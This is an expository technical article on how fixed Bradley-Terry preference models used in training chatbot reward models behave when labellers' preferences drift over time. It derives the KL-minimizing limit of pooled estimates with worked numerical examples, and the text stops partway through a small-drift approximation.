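# What a fixed preference model converges to when the preferences behind its data change

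## What does a fixed preference model assume about its data?

A preference model is a statistical model that scores options using a record of choices between pairs of them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make those choices most probable. AI developers use such models to train chatbots. The options are then answers to a user's question, the people who choose between them are labellers, and each recorded choice is a label. The usual model has one fixed set of scores for the whole record, whether the labels were collected over an afternoon or over two years.

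A hypothetical labeller, Ruth, compares a brief answer with a detailed one on 100 questions and picks the brief one 80 times. The next year she repeats the task and picks the brief one 20 times. If someone combines both years into one file without the dates, it holds 200 comparisons, with 100 wins for brief and 100 for detailed. A labeller who was indifferent in both years could have produced the same file, and so could one who picked brief 20 times in the first year and 80 in the second. Anyone working from the file would reasonably conclude that Ruth is indifferent, although she had a clear preference each year.

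### Utilities and log-odds

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a number u, its utility. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half, meaning indifference, when u_A − u_B is zero. If p is the probability of choosing A, the odds on A are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). In a Bradley-Terry model the log-odds equal u_A − u_B, so certainty would require an infinite difference in utility. In her first year Ruth picks the brief answer with odds of four to one, so its utility exceeds that of the detailed answer by ln 4, about 1.39. In her second year the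 odds reverse, and the difference is −1.39.

The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so utilities of 1.39 and 0 predict the same choices as 101.39 and 100, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two pairs. Statisticians therefore fix the overall level by convention. For example, *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes the utilities sum to zero.

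The Boltzmann model covers choices among any number of options. Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility times a constant β:

P(c chosen from the set C) = exp(β·u_c) / Σ exp(β·u_c′), with the sum running over every option c′ in C

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use this formula for many kinds of human feedback, from comparing two robot movements to switching the robot off, and interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is. The person picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. With two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β·u_A) gives the probability of choosing A as σ(β(u_A − u_B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the utilities multiplied by β.

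Because of that stretching, β can't be found from the labels alone when the utilities can take any value. Ruth's 1.39 could be a utility difference of 1.39 with β = 1, or about 0.69 with β = 2. Both predict 80 per cent, and their predictions stay identical however many options and comparisons one adds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that estimating β requires a calibration task for which the experimenter already knows the reward. Most people set β to 1 instead of estimating it.

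Standard practice keeps β fixed, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it from one comparison to the next, according to how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be. If all of a labeller's log-odds double from one year to the next, she may like the same things twice as strongly, or she may have become a more careful judge, which would mean a higher β. The labels fit both explanations equally well. The simplest course is to fold β into the utilities and count either change as a change in them.

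### The likelihood, and who maximizes it

To fit the model, one writes down the probability it gives to every observed choice and looks for the utilities that make the product of those probabilities as large as possible. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

ln L(u) = Σ ln σ(u_winner − u_loser), with one term for each comparison

Comparisons of the same pair contribute identical terms, so the sum collapses. Write n_AB for the number of times A beat B:

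ln L(u) = Σ [ n_AB · ln σ(u_A − u_B) + n_BA · ln σ(u_B − u_A) ], with one bracket for each pair

The second form contains only win counts and utilities, so the order of the labels doesn't affect the answer. For Ruth's file, with d the utility of brief minus that of detailed, the sum is 100·ln σ(d) + 100·ln σ(−d), which is largest at d = 0. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that fitting the model is a logistic regression.

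This likelihood is widely used in AI development. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a neural network whose total score for a clip serves as u, and adjusted the likelihood by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Such a network is a reward model, and the AI system being trained learns to behave in ways that score highly on it. Each entry in their database recorded the two clips and the judgment, but not the date.

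*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does not use a separate reward model. It divides the probability that the language model under training gives an answer by the probability that a reference model gives the same answer. It then uses the logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, as the utility in the likelihood above. The paper also calls its constant β, but this β controls how far training may pull the language model from the reference model and is unrelated to anyone's rationality. Because a labeller compares answers to the same prompt, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards doesn't change the predictions. Each entry in the data also consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer.

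Leaderboards use the same mathematics to compare whole AI systems. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The site first ranked models by Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts a player's score slightly after every game. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the group behind the site, announced the switch to a Bradley-Terry fit. The order of the votes affects Elo ratings but not a Bradley-Terry fit, which needs only the totals.

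### One set of utilities for every label

The log-likelihood rests on two assumptions. Adding the terms assumes that the choices are independent given the utilities, and using the same u in every term assumes that one set of utilities produced them all. Bong and colleagues state both assumptions when they introduce the ordinary model, in which results for a given pair are independent and identically distributed. Ruth's two hundred choices would then be like two hundred tosses of the same coin.

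Researchers know that assuming fixed preferences is a simplification. The *Survey* observes that preference-learning methods typically make this assumption, and contrasts it with psychological research finding that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so their answers vary over time and with how the question is asked. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the assumption unrealistic. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, identify it as a key assumption of current methods for tuning language models on preferences.

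The assumption that preferences stay fixed is easy to overlook because a Bradley-Terry model allows for people contradicting themselves. Someone with steady utilities who prefers brief answers four to one will still pick the detailed answer one time in five. The fit therefore treats contradictory labels as noise, and once the dates are removed, a real change of mind looks like the same kind of noise.

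How much this matters in practice depends first on how long data collection lasted. The experiments of Christiano and colleagues needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time, enough for labellers to get tired or learn the task but hardly enough for their values to change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena's rankings, draws on votes from April 2023 to January 2025, and what people want from a chatbot could have changed a good deal over those 21 months.

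The obvious repair is to put the date back. In a dated model, usually known as the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, every utility is a function of time t:

ln( p_AB(t) / (1 − p_AB(t)) ) = u_A(t) − u_B(t)

A dynamic Bradley-Terry model is the ordinary model at any one moment, but its utilities can change over time. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) credits the idea to Fahrmeir and Tutz, who applied it to sports results in 1994, and notes its role in the Glicko rating system. Son and colleagues apply it to language models by making the reward depend on time as well as on the prompt and the answer.

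Letting utilities vary by date adds parameters, though. A fixed model of ten options has nine free utilities, while a model with a separate set for each of 24 months has 216, and some months may contain only one comparison. Dated models therefore have to combine data from different dates. Bong and colleagues assume that preferences change smoothly and average the data over neighbouring dates. Son and colleagues multiply each label's weight by a constant factor for every step of its age. At a factor of 0.9, a label ten steps older than another counts for about a third as much. As the factor approaches 1, the model approaches the fixed model.

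### What changes when a dataset changes

Pooling needs a few terms of its own. A preference state is the set of utilities that generates the labels during one period, and drift is any change of preference state during data collection, sudden or gradual. Ruth has two preference states. (Carroll and colleagues work with a broader notion, the "cognitive state", which takes in beliefs and emotions as well, anything that affects how a person evaluates what an AI does.)

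The label share of a period is the fraction of all labels that comes from it. Ruth's two years have a share of one half each. If she had made 300 comparisons in the first year and 100 in the second, with each year's win rate unchanged, the shares would be 0.75 and 0.25, and brief would have won 260 of the 400 comparisons, or 65 per cent. Her tastes are the same in both cases, and only the number of comparisons she made each year differs.

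The comparison schedule records which pairs of options people compared, how often, and in which period. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a "comparison distribution" as the frequency with which each pair appears, regardless of which option wins. A schedule gives that frequency for each period. *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (2021) explicitly allows the set of compared pairs to differ from one date to the next.

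Mix all the periods in proportion to their label shares, drop the dates, and the result is the pooled distribution. In symbols, let λ_k be the label share of period k, q_k the fraction of that period's labels that goes to the pair A and B, and p_k the probability that A beats B in that period. A label drawn at random from the pool then compares A with B and has A as the winner with probability

Σ λ_k · q_k · p_k, with the sum running over the periods

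If the pair is equally common in every period, its pooled win rate is the average of the p_k weighted by each period's share of all labels, which is how 80 and 20 per cent became 65. Otherwise, the weights are each period's share of that pair's labels. For example, a pair that labellers saw only in the first year keeps its first-year win rate, however many labels they give other pairs in the second.

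The formula also helps distinguish the things people can mean when they say a preference dataset has changed over time. The labellers may have changed their minds, other people may have taken over the labelling, or the pairs being compared may be different.

Replacing a labeller has the same effect on the pooled data as a labeller changing her mind. Suppose Ruth leaves after the first year and her colleague Omar, who picks the brief answer 20 times in 100, labels the second year's data. Every p_k stays the same, and so does everything that anyone can compute from the undated file. Son and colleagues count a change in the demographics of the people asked among the causes of drift, alongside new information and cultural trends. The *Survey* reports that fitting one reward to several labellers who disagree is already common practice, and Ruth's two years of data enter the likelihood in the same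 way as data from two such labellers.

A person whose preferences change can raise ethical questions that two people with different preferences do not. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order some. The assistant may also have influenced her change of mind. The win counts don't show whether conflicting preferences came from one person or two, or whether the assistant influenced them.

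New pairs, by contrast, change q_k but not p_k. If one preference state holds throughout and the Bradley-Terry model fits it, the same utilities are correct for every pair, and an uneven schedule only makes some of them harder to estimate. The schedule affects the utilities the model converges to when it changes along with the preferences. This is likely in reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues took their clips from an agent that was still learning, so later comparisons showed different behaviour from earlier ones, and they chose the pairs for which predictions varied most across several copies of the reward model. If the labellers in such a project change halfway through, the new ones will judge different material from the old ones.

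Leaderboards handle changes to a model well by listing each version separately. LMSYS, for example, lists two dated versions of the same OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0314 (which scored 1106 at the time of the post) and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (1112). But a pooled fit has no way to represent a change in the voters.

A fixed model can fail even without drift. If people on a single afternoon tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities can reproduce that cycle. Drift causes a more basic problem, because the utilities behind Ruth's first hundred labels differ from those behind her second hundred. Bong and colleagues concede that when no Bradley-Terry model generated the data, there is no true parameter to compare an estimate with. The fitting software will still return a number, and under fairly mild conditions that number will converge as labels accumulate. This leaves the question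 of what the number estimates if no single set of utilities produced the labels.

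## What does the estimate converge to when no parameter is true?

As labels accumulate, the pooled estimate converges to the utilities whose predictions come closest to the pooled distribution. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average loss in log-probability from predicting with the model instead of the pooled distribution itself. Statisticians call this limit the pseudo-true parameter. It always describes a possible set of preferences, though not necessarily one that anyone held.

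### From average log-likelihood to KL divergence

The result holds for maximum likelihood in general, and the argument for it is short. Let g(x) be the true probability of a label x, and let f_θ(x) be the probability that the model gives to the same label when its parameter is θ. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of labels n doesn't move its maximum, so one can work with the average:

(1/n) Σ ln f_θ(x_i), with one term for each label

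By the law of large numbers, as n grows with θ fixed, the average tends to its expected value under the true distribution, E_g[ln f_θ(x)]. In the version of Ruth's file with 300 comparisons from the first year and 100 from the second, the brief answer wins 65 per cent of the time. A model that gives the brief answer an 80 per cent chance of winning scores ln 0.8 = −0.223 on each win and ln 0.2 = −1.609 on each loss. Its average is −0.708 and stays there as more labels are added in the same proportions.

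The next step splits this expected value in two:

E_g[ln f_θ(x)] = E_g[ln g(x)] − E_g[ln( g(x) / f_θ(x) )]

The first term on the right doesn't contain θ. It is the score of someone who predicts with the true probabilities, which is −0.647 for Ruth's file. The second term is the KL divergence from g to f_θ. For the prediction of 80 per cent, it is the difference between −0.647 and −0.708, about 0.061. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the distributions matters. If the true rate were 80 per cent and the model predicted 65, the divergence would be 0.054 instead of 0.061.

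Since the first term is constant, the parameter that maximizes the expected log-likelihood also minimizes the KL divergence. The maximum-likelihood estimate maximizes the average log-likelihood, which approaches the expected log-likelihood, so the estimate approaches the KL minimizer. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the same argument and call the closest distribution the "KL-projection" of the true one onto the model.

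Over Ruth's 400 labels, a divergence of 0.061 per label adds up to 24.4. Her file is therefore e^24.4, or about 38 billion, times more probable under a constant preference of 65 per cent than under one of 80 per cent, even though 80 per cent is exactly right for 300 of the labels.

The argument has a gap. It shows that the average converges at each separate value of θ, which does not guarantee that the location of the maximum converges too. The economist Halbert White gave conditions that close the gap. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, assumes in effect that:

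- the observations are independent draws from one distribution;
- the allowed parameter values form a closed and bounded set, and the model's probabilities change continuously with the parameter;
- the log-probabilities are not so extreme that their averages fail to exist;
- exactly one parameter value minimizes the KL divergence.

The estimate then converges to that value. White calls it a quasi-maximum likelihood estimate because the likelihood comes from a model that may be wrong. White warns that the estimate may not be consistent for the parameters a researcher cares about.

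Much of this was known before 1982. Robert Berk had worked out a Bayesian counterpart in 1966. In 1967 Peter Huber proved that maximum-likelihood estimates converge under general conditions that don't require the true distribution to belong to the model. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike emphasized that the limit can be interpreted as the parameter that minimizes KL divergence. White combined these results with tests for misspecification.

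Preference data can violate the first of White's conditions because labels from different periods don't come from one distribution. If labels are drawn at random from the pool, each follows the pooled distribution, and White's theorem applies directly. Labels that arrive in date order lead to the same limit as long as each period's share of the labels and the comparison schedule stabilize, because the average over the whole file is the average of the separate periods' averages, weighted by label share. White later treated such data in a 1994 monograph. Shalizi's review of that book, *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, notes its careful treatment of dependent and heterogeneous data and summarizes its weaker goal as convergence to the best approximation to the truth.

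The other difficulty is that the comparisons are not always independent. Christiano and colleagues chose their pairs using the reward model they were training, so earlier labels affected which pairs came next. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing pairs this way makes the observations dependent and can bias the estimates. They report a convergence proof for their own Bayesian version of the model, which relies on choosing some of the pairs at random.

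### One term for each pair

For comparisons, the KL divergence breaks up into pieces that are easy to interpret. Let w_AB be the fraction of all labels that compare A with B, and let p̄_AB be the fraction of those that A wins in the pooled distribution. In terms of the label shares λ_k, the pair frequencies q_k and the win probabilities p_k of each period:

w_AB = Σ λ_k · q_k

p̄_AB = Σ λ_k · q_k · p_k / w_AB

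The divergence from the pooled distribution to a Bradley-Terry model with utilities u is then

D(u) = Σ w_AB · KL( p̄_AB ‖ σ(u_A − u_B) ), with one term for each pair

where KL(p ‖ m) = p·ln(p/m) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−m)) is the divergence between two win probabilities.

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for any distribution of comparisons, including those that no Bradley-Terry model can match. The proof combines the two possible results for each pair, A beating B and B beating A, into one term. That term equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on the utilities. A language-model dataset has one such term for each prompt and pair of answers.

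The decomposition gives every pair a target, p̄_AB, and a weight, w_AB. The target is an average of win probabilities, not of utilities, and the two averages generally differ. The weight determines how strongly a pair affects the compromise when the utilities can't meet every target. A pair that labellers compared a thousand times counts ten times as much as one they compared a hundred times.

With a single pair, some utility difference reproduces any win rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the divergence from Ruth's undated file falls to zero. Although the Bradley-Terry model is correctly specified for that file, it is misspecified for the dated one, because no constant utility difference gives a win rate of 80 per cent in one year and 20 per cent in the next. A perfect fit to pooled data is therefore not evidence that preferences stayed the same.

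Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model can match the data exactly only if each option can be given a positive strength such that the odds of A over B equal A's strength divided by B's. With three or more options, the odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Every preference state in a Bradley-Terry model satisfies this rule, but a mixture of two such states usually doesn't, and then the fitted model can't match all the odds in the data.

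One might object that the pooled distribution is an artificial thing to be close to, since no labeller's choices ever followed it. But the same utilities come out if one measures the distance to the preference states themselves. For one pair with the win probability m under the model,

Σ λ_k · KL(p_k ‖ m) = KL(p̄ ‖ m) + Σ λ_k · KL(p_k ‖ p̄)

with λ_k here standing for each period's share of that pair's labels. The last sum doesn't contain m, so minimizing the average divergence from the separate periods is the same as minimizing the divergence from the pool. Adding up the pairs extends this to any number of options. The pseudo-true parameter is thus also the best single compromise between the preference states, when the measure is KL divergence and each label counts equally.

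The last sum is the extra loss from using one set of utilities for all periods. In Ruth's unequal file, a prediction of 65 per cent has a divergence of 0.054 from her first year and 0.426 from her second. Weighting these by 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.147 per label. A fixed model can't avoid this loss however much data it has, but a model with the right utilities for each year would.

### Observed wins match expected wins

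At its minimum, the divergence has a slope of zero in every direction. The slope of one pair's term with respect to u_A is w_AB·(σ(u_A − u_B) − p̄_AB), the pair's weight times the error in its predicted win probability. Adding up A's opponents and setting the total to zero gives the score equations:

Σ w_AB · σ(u_A − u_B) = Σ w_AB · p̄_AB, with both sums over A's opponents B

Each option has one such equation. The left side is the fraction of all labels that the model expects A to win, and the right side is the fraction that A does win. The pooled estimate satisfies the same equations with counts in place of fractions, so the expected number of wins equals the observed number for every option. Geyer (2013) shows in *5601 Notes* that, for misspecified models in general, the derivative of the log-likelihood at the pseudo-true parameter is zero on average under the true distribution. The equations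 in fractions are a case of this rule.

The match holds for each option's total over the whole dataset, but not necessarily for separate pairs or periods. In Ruth's unequal file, the fitted model correctly predicts 260 total wins for brief. But it predicts 45 too few in the first year (195 instead of 240) and 45 too many in the second (65 instead of 20), and these errors cancel in the total.

A Boltzmann model often describes options by their features instead of giving each one a free utility. Let φ(c) be a list of measurable properties of option c, such as the length of an answer, and let its utility be θ·φ(c), a weighted sum of those properties. The log-probability of choosing c from the set C is

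β·θ·φ(c) − ln Σ exp(β·θ·φ(c′)), with the sum running over the options c′ in C

Its derivative with respect to θ is β times the difference between the features of the chosen option and the features that the model expects on average from that set. Setting the average derivative to zero gives

average of φ(chosen option) = average of Σ P(c′ chosen from C) · φ(c′)

Suppose one feature is 1 for an answer that cites a source and 0 for one that doesn't. If 70 per cent of the answers that labellers chose in the first period cited a source, and 40 per cent did in an equally large second period, the fitted model predicts 55 per cent over the whole dataset, even if the labellers went from liking citations to disliking them. If each option has its own indicator feature, the equation reduces to the earlier equation for wins.

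Large neural networks satisfy only a looser version of the equations for wins. Changing one weight moves the scores of many answers at once, so errors cancel only across whole groups of comparisons, with each error multiplied by how much the weight affects the difference between the two scores. A network flexible enough to score every answer independently would satisfy the original equations, but a less flexible one may get the total wins for a particular answer wrong. The theory also describes the best parameter available, while training may stop before reaching it or settle in a local optimum.

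### When the limit is unique and finite

For models with a separate utility for each option, the total divergence is convex. The second derivative of a pair's term with respect to the utility difference is the pair's weight times σ(u_A − u_B)·(1 − σ(u_A − u_B)), which is positive whenever people compare the pair. Moving downhill from any starting point therefore leads towards the same lowest value, without getting stuck at a worse local optimum.

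A bowl-shaped loss can still be flat in some directions. One such direction is a shift of every utility by the same amount, which the convention that the utilities sum to zero removes. A worse one arises if the options fall into two groups that nobody ever compared with each other, such as poems compared only with poems and recipes only with recipes. Raising the utility of every poem by 10 then changes no prediction about the recorded pairs, so the data don't determine the poems' utilities relative to the recipes'. The minimum is unique, apart from the overall level, exactly when a chain of comparisons links every option to every other. The chain can include comparisons from several periods, so the pooled data can connect all the options even if no single period's data did.

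Options can also be more or less strongly connected. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that, in the simplest setting, equals the number of options times an eigenvalue of a matrix recording how often each pair appears. It is zero when the options fall into separate groups and small when only a few comparisons link them. Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to this measure. Jayasinghe and colleagues also note that sparse or poorly connected comparisons can make estimates unstable.

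Even when the likelihood can have at most one maximum, it may have none. If A wins every comparison with B, the likelihood keeps rising as u_A − u_B grows, so no finite difference maximizes it. Lester Ford gave the condition that rules this out in 1957. However the options are divided into two groups, each group must contain an option that beats some option in the other at least once.

The pooled distribution meets Ford's condition whenever the comparisons connect the options and every preference state has finite utilities, because each option then has some chance of winning. A small dataset may still fail to meet it. If Ruth prefers brief answers four to one, she has about an 11 per cent chance of picking the brief one ten times in a row, and the estimate from those ten labels is infinite. White's theorem avoids this by assuming a bounded set of parameters. If the true minimizer is infinite,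 the estimate will sit at whatever bound the user chose.

Drift can turn an infinite estimate into a finite one. Suppose that Ruth makes no random choices at all. She picks the brief answer in all 300 comparisons of the first year and the detailed one in all 100 of the second. Fitted to the first year alone, the difference d in favour of brief goes to plus infinity, and fitted to the second year alone it goes to minus infinity. The pooled log-likelihood is

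300·ln σ(d) + 100·ln σ(−d)

which has its maximum at σ(d) = 0.75, so d = ln 3, about 1.10. The pooled fit describes somebody with a moderate preference for brief answers who picks the other kind a quarter of the time. In fact Ruth never wavered within either year, and the figure of 1.10 depends only on how many labels she gave in each.

A few contrary labels are enough to make the estimate finite. With 99 labels for brief and one for detailed, the estimate drops from infinity to ln 99, about 4.6. With more than two options, the reversals must also involve enough of them to satisfy Ford's condition. If a labeller always ranks A above B above C in one period and B above A above C in the next, C never wins. The pooled fit then gives a finite difference between A and B, but the utility of C falls without limit.

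### A test on synthetic data

The convergence proved in the theorem also appears in a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, who knew the pseudo-true scores in advance. They used 16 random items, each serving as both a context and a possible response. A small neural network assigned every response in every context a target score between −1 and 1. They generated one set of training comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model with those scores. For the other set, they altered the win probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them.

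To alter the preferences, the researchers picked cycles of three responses, A, B and C, and raised the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same small amount. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, so its total stayed the same. The target scores therefore still solved the score equations and remained the KL minimizer. They then trained networks with the same architecture on samples of increasing size and averaged the results over five runs.

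| Comparisons | Error in scores, Bradley-Terry data | Error in scores, altered data | Error in pair probabilities, Bradley-Terry data | Error in pair probabilities, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.100 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
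| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The error in scores is the root-mean-square distance from the target, and it falls at about the same pace for both kinds of data. With five runs, the lower final figure for the altered data is probably not meaningful. The error in pair probabilities is the average gap between the predicted and the true win rate. With the altered data, it is still 6.6 percentage points at the largest sample, more than twice the figure for the Bradley-Terry data. It was still falling slowly, so 6.6 points does not measure the lowest value it would reach with more labels. More labels brought the networks closer to the best available scores, but those scores do not give accurate win rates for every pair.

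The experiment tests misspecification in general and does not involve drift, since all the altered labels came from one unchanging distribution with cycles. The theorem still applies to the pooled distribution of a drifting dataset, but the experiment can't show how large the errors from drift would be in practice. The experiment also measures error against the pooled win rates, and under drift a prediction can match those rates exactly and still be wrong in every period.

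### Bayesian estimates have the same limit

A Bayesian analysis multiplies a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible utilities, by the likelihood to get a posterior. If the model has fixed utilities, the posterior doesn't follow a change in preferences, because the likelihood still doesn't depend on the order of the labels.

Ruth's unequal file shows why the limit is shared. After 400 labels, the likelihood favours a win rate of 65 per cent over one of 80 per cent by 38 billion to one, so a prior would have to favour 80 per cent by the same factor to keep the two equally credible. Another 400 labels in the same proportions would square that ratio. Any prior that gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the KL minimizer eventually loses its influence.

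Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain more than one point, and that it need not settle within that set. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk found that exponential models, which include logistic regression and hence the Bradley-Terry model, behave well under mild assumptions. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much richer models, showing that the posterior concentrates near the point in the support of the prior that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the usual assumptions are not enough. They also sketch an extension to data that are independent but not identically distributed, as labels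 from different periods are.

The prior continues to affect the estimate wherever the data are uninformative. If nobody compares the poems with the recipes, the posterior for the gap between the two groups depends on the prior, however many comparisons are made within each group. The prior also keeps the estimate finite in small datasets where the maximum likelihood estimate would be infinite.

Developers already use Bayesian preference models of this kind. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about various qualities of a text from that user's pairwise choices, then combine specialized language models in those proportions. Their posterior concentrates on the weights that minimize the expected log-loss, or equivalently the KL divergence. They state that these are the user's real weights provided that the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model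 with one fixed set of weights. A user who changed priorities during data collection would break that condition, but the posterior would still narrow around a single set of weights.

The review *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) cautions that pseudo-true parameters may not be meaningful or desirable, particularly when the data contain outliers, to which KL divergence is very sensitive. The single contrary label that brought an infinite estimate down to 4.6 illustrates this sensitivity. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) argues that a researcher needs to report only the pseudo-true value when the audience's priors treat the misspecification as vanishingly small, at least for a large class of decisions. That argument fits a labeller whose tastes shifted slightly, but it doesn't cover Ruth, whose preference reversed.

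## With two options and two periods, what number comes out?

When labellers compare only two options, finding the limit takes a pocket calculator. The fit matches the pooled win rate of a single pair exactly, so the limit is the log-odds of that rate. Let d₁ and d₂ be the utility differences u_A − u_B in the two periods, and let w be the label share of the first period. The pooled win rate of A and the limit d* are

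p̄ = w·σ(d₁) + (1 − w)·σ(d₂)

d* = ln( p̄ / (1 − p̄) )

The formula turns each utility difference into a probability, averages the probabilities, and turns the average back into a utility difference. Averaging the utility differences directly would give a different number, because σ is nonlinear.

### A worked example

Suppose Ruth now compares a formal answer, A, with a casual one, B. In the first year, A's utility is 3 higher than B's, and she picks A in 95.3 per cent of comparisons. In the second year, A's utility is 1 lower, and she picks it in 26.9 per cent. If she gives the same number of labels each year, A's pooled win rate is 61.1 per cent, and the fixed model's estimate of the utility difference converges to the log-odds of that rate, 0.45.

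The average of her two utility differences is 1, more than twice the limit, and her current difference is −1. Anyone predicting her next choice from the pooled estimate would give the formal answer a 61% chance of winning, when its actual chance is 27%.

Changing only the number of labels from each year gives these results:

| First year's label share | Average utility difference | Limit |
|---|---|---|
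| 0.9 | 2.60 | 2.03 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.68 |

At a share of 0.3, the average utility difference is slightly positive, which puts the formal answer ahead, but the pooled fit puts the casual answer ahead.

To find every share at which this happens, work out where each column crosses zero. The average utility difference is 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1, which is positive when w is above 0.25. The limit is positive when the pooled win rate is above one half:

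0.953·w + 0.269·(1 − w) > 0.5, so w > 0.231 / 0.684 = 0.338

For any first-year share between 0.25 and 0.338, the pooled fit ranks the casual answer first even though the formal one has the higher average utility. The formal answer's win rate is 45.3 percentage points above one half in the first year and 23.1 points below it in the second, so one first-year label offsets about two second-year labels in the pooled fit, compared with three in the average of the utilities.

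The average utility difference is only a benchmark here, because the labels can't show whether β was the same in both years.

Ruth's consistency can change which answer ranks higher. If her tastes stay the same but β is halved, both differences halve, to 1.5 and −0.5. With the first year's share still at 0.3, the limit becomes +0.04, and the formal answer now ranks higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reversal in a population of two types of people choosing among three answers. Halving β there moves the answer with the higher average utility from below a rival to above it.

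These reversals depend on the size of β. When β is very small, σ is nearly straight over the relevant range, so the pooled fit ranks the two options by average utility. When β is very large, Ruth always picks her favourite of the year, so the fit ranks higher the option that was her favourite for most of the labels.

The pooled fit and the average utility can rank the two options differently only if one period supplied more labels than the other. With equal shares, the pooled win rate is above one half exactly when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂). This holds exactly when d₁ + d₂ is positive, which is also when the average utility difference is positive.

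### Why strong preferences count for so little

A label records which option won, but not by how much. The win probability rises by 23.1 percentage points when the utility difference goes from 0 to 1, by 2.9 points from 3 to 4, and by less than 0.2 points from 6 to 7. Once Ruth picks the formal answer almost every time, her choices barely change if she comes to like it even more.

If the first year's share stays at 0.3 but that year's utility difference rises from 3 to 30, the average utility difference rises from 0.2 to 8.3. The limit moves only from −0.10 to −0.05, so the casual answer is still ahead. When the first year's share is below about 0.316, no first-year preference, however strong, can put the formal answer ahead.

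*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes the same effect for what it calls hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but is missing from the data. The date is hidden context if it has been deleted. When utilities follow a roughly normal distribution, preference learning gives very high and very low ones less weight than they would have in an average. In one of the paper's examples, it gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about receiving information on Pell Grants. Ruth's first-year preferences are similarly underweighted when they supply 30 per cent of the labels.

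*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) finds that a broader class of smooth curves rising from 0 to 1 flattens at the extremes, as the logistic curve does. Conversely, a tiny change in a near-certain win rate implies a large change in utility. The paper's example includes win rates of 98.01 and 99.99 per cent, which in a Bradley-Terry model correspond to utility differences of about 3.9 and 9.2.

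As a result, a few contrary labels greatly weaken the estimate of a strong preference. Suppose Ruth's difference changes from 3 to −1 after 100 labels. She must then give about 3,300 more labels before the pooled limit comes within 0.1 of her new difference. If it instead changes from −1 to 3, she needs about 14,400, because even a small share of old labels keeps the win rate noticeably below 95.3 per cent.

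### An approximation for small drift

When the two utility differences are close together, a short formula shows how far the limit is from their average. Let μ be the mean of the differences and v their variance, both weighted by label share:

μ = w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂

v = w·(1 − w)·(d₁ − d₂)²

First expand σ around μ. The deviations from the mean average out to zero, so the first correction comes from the curvature:

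p̄ ≈ σ(μ) + (v/2)·σ″(μ)

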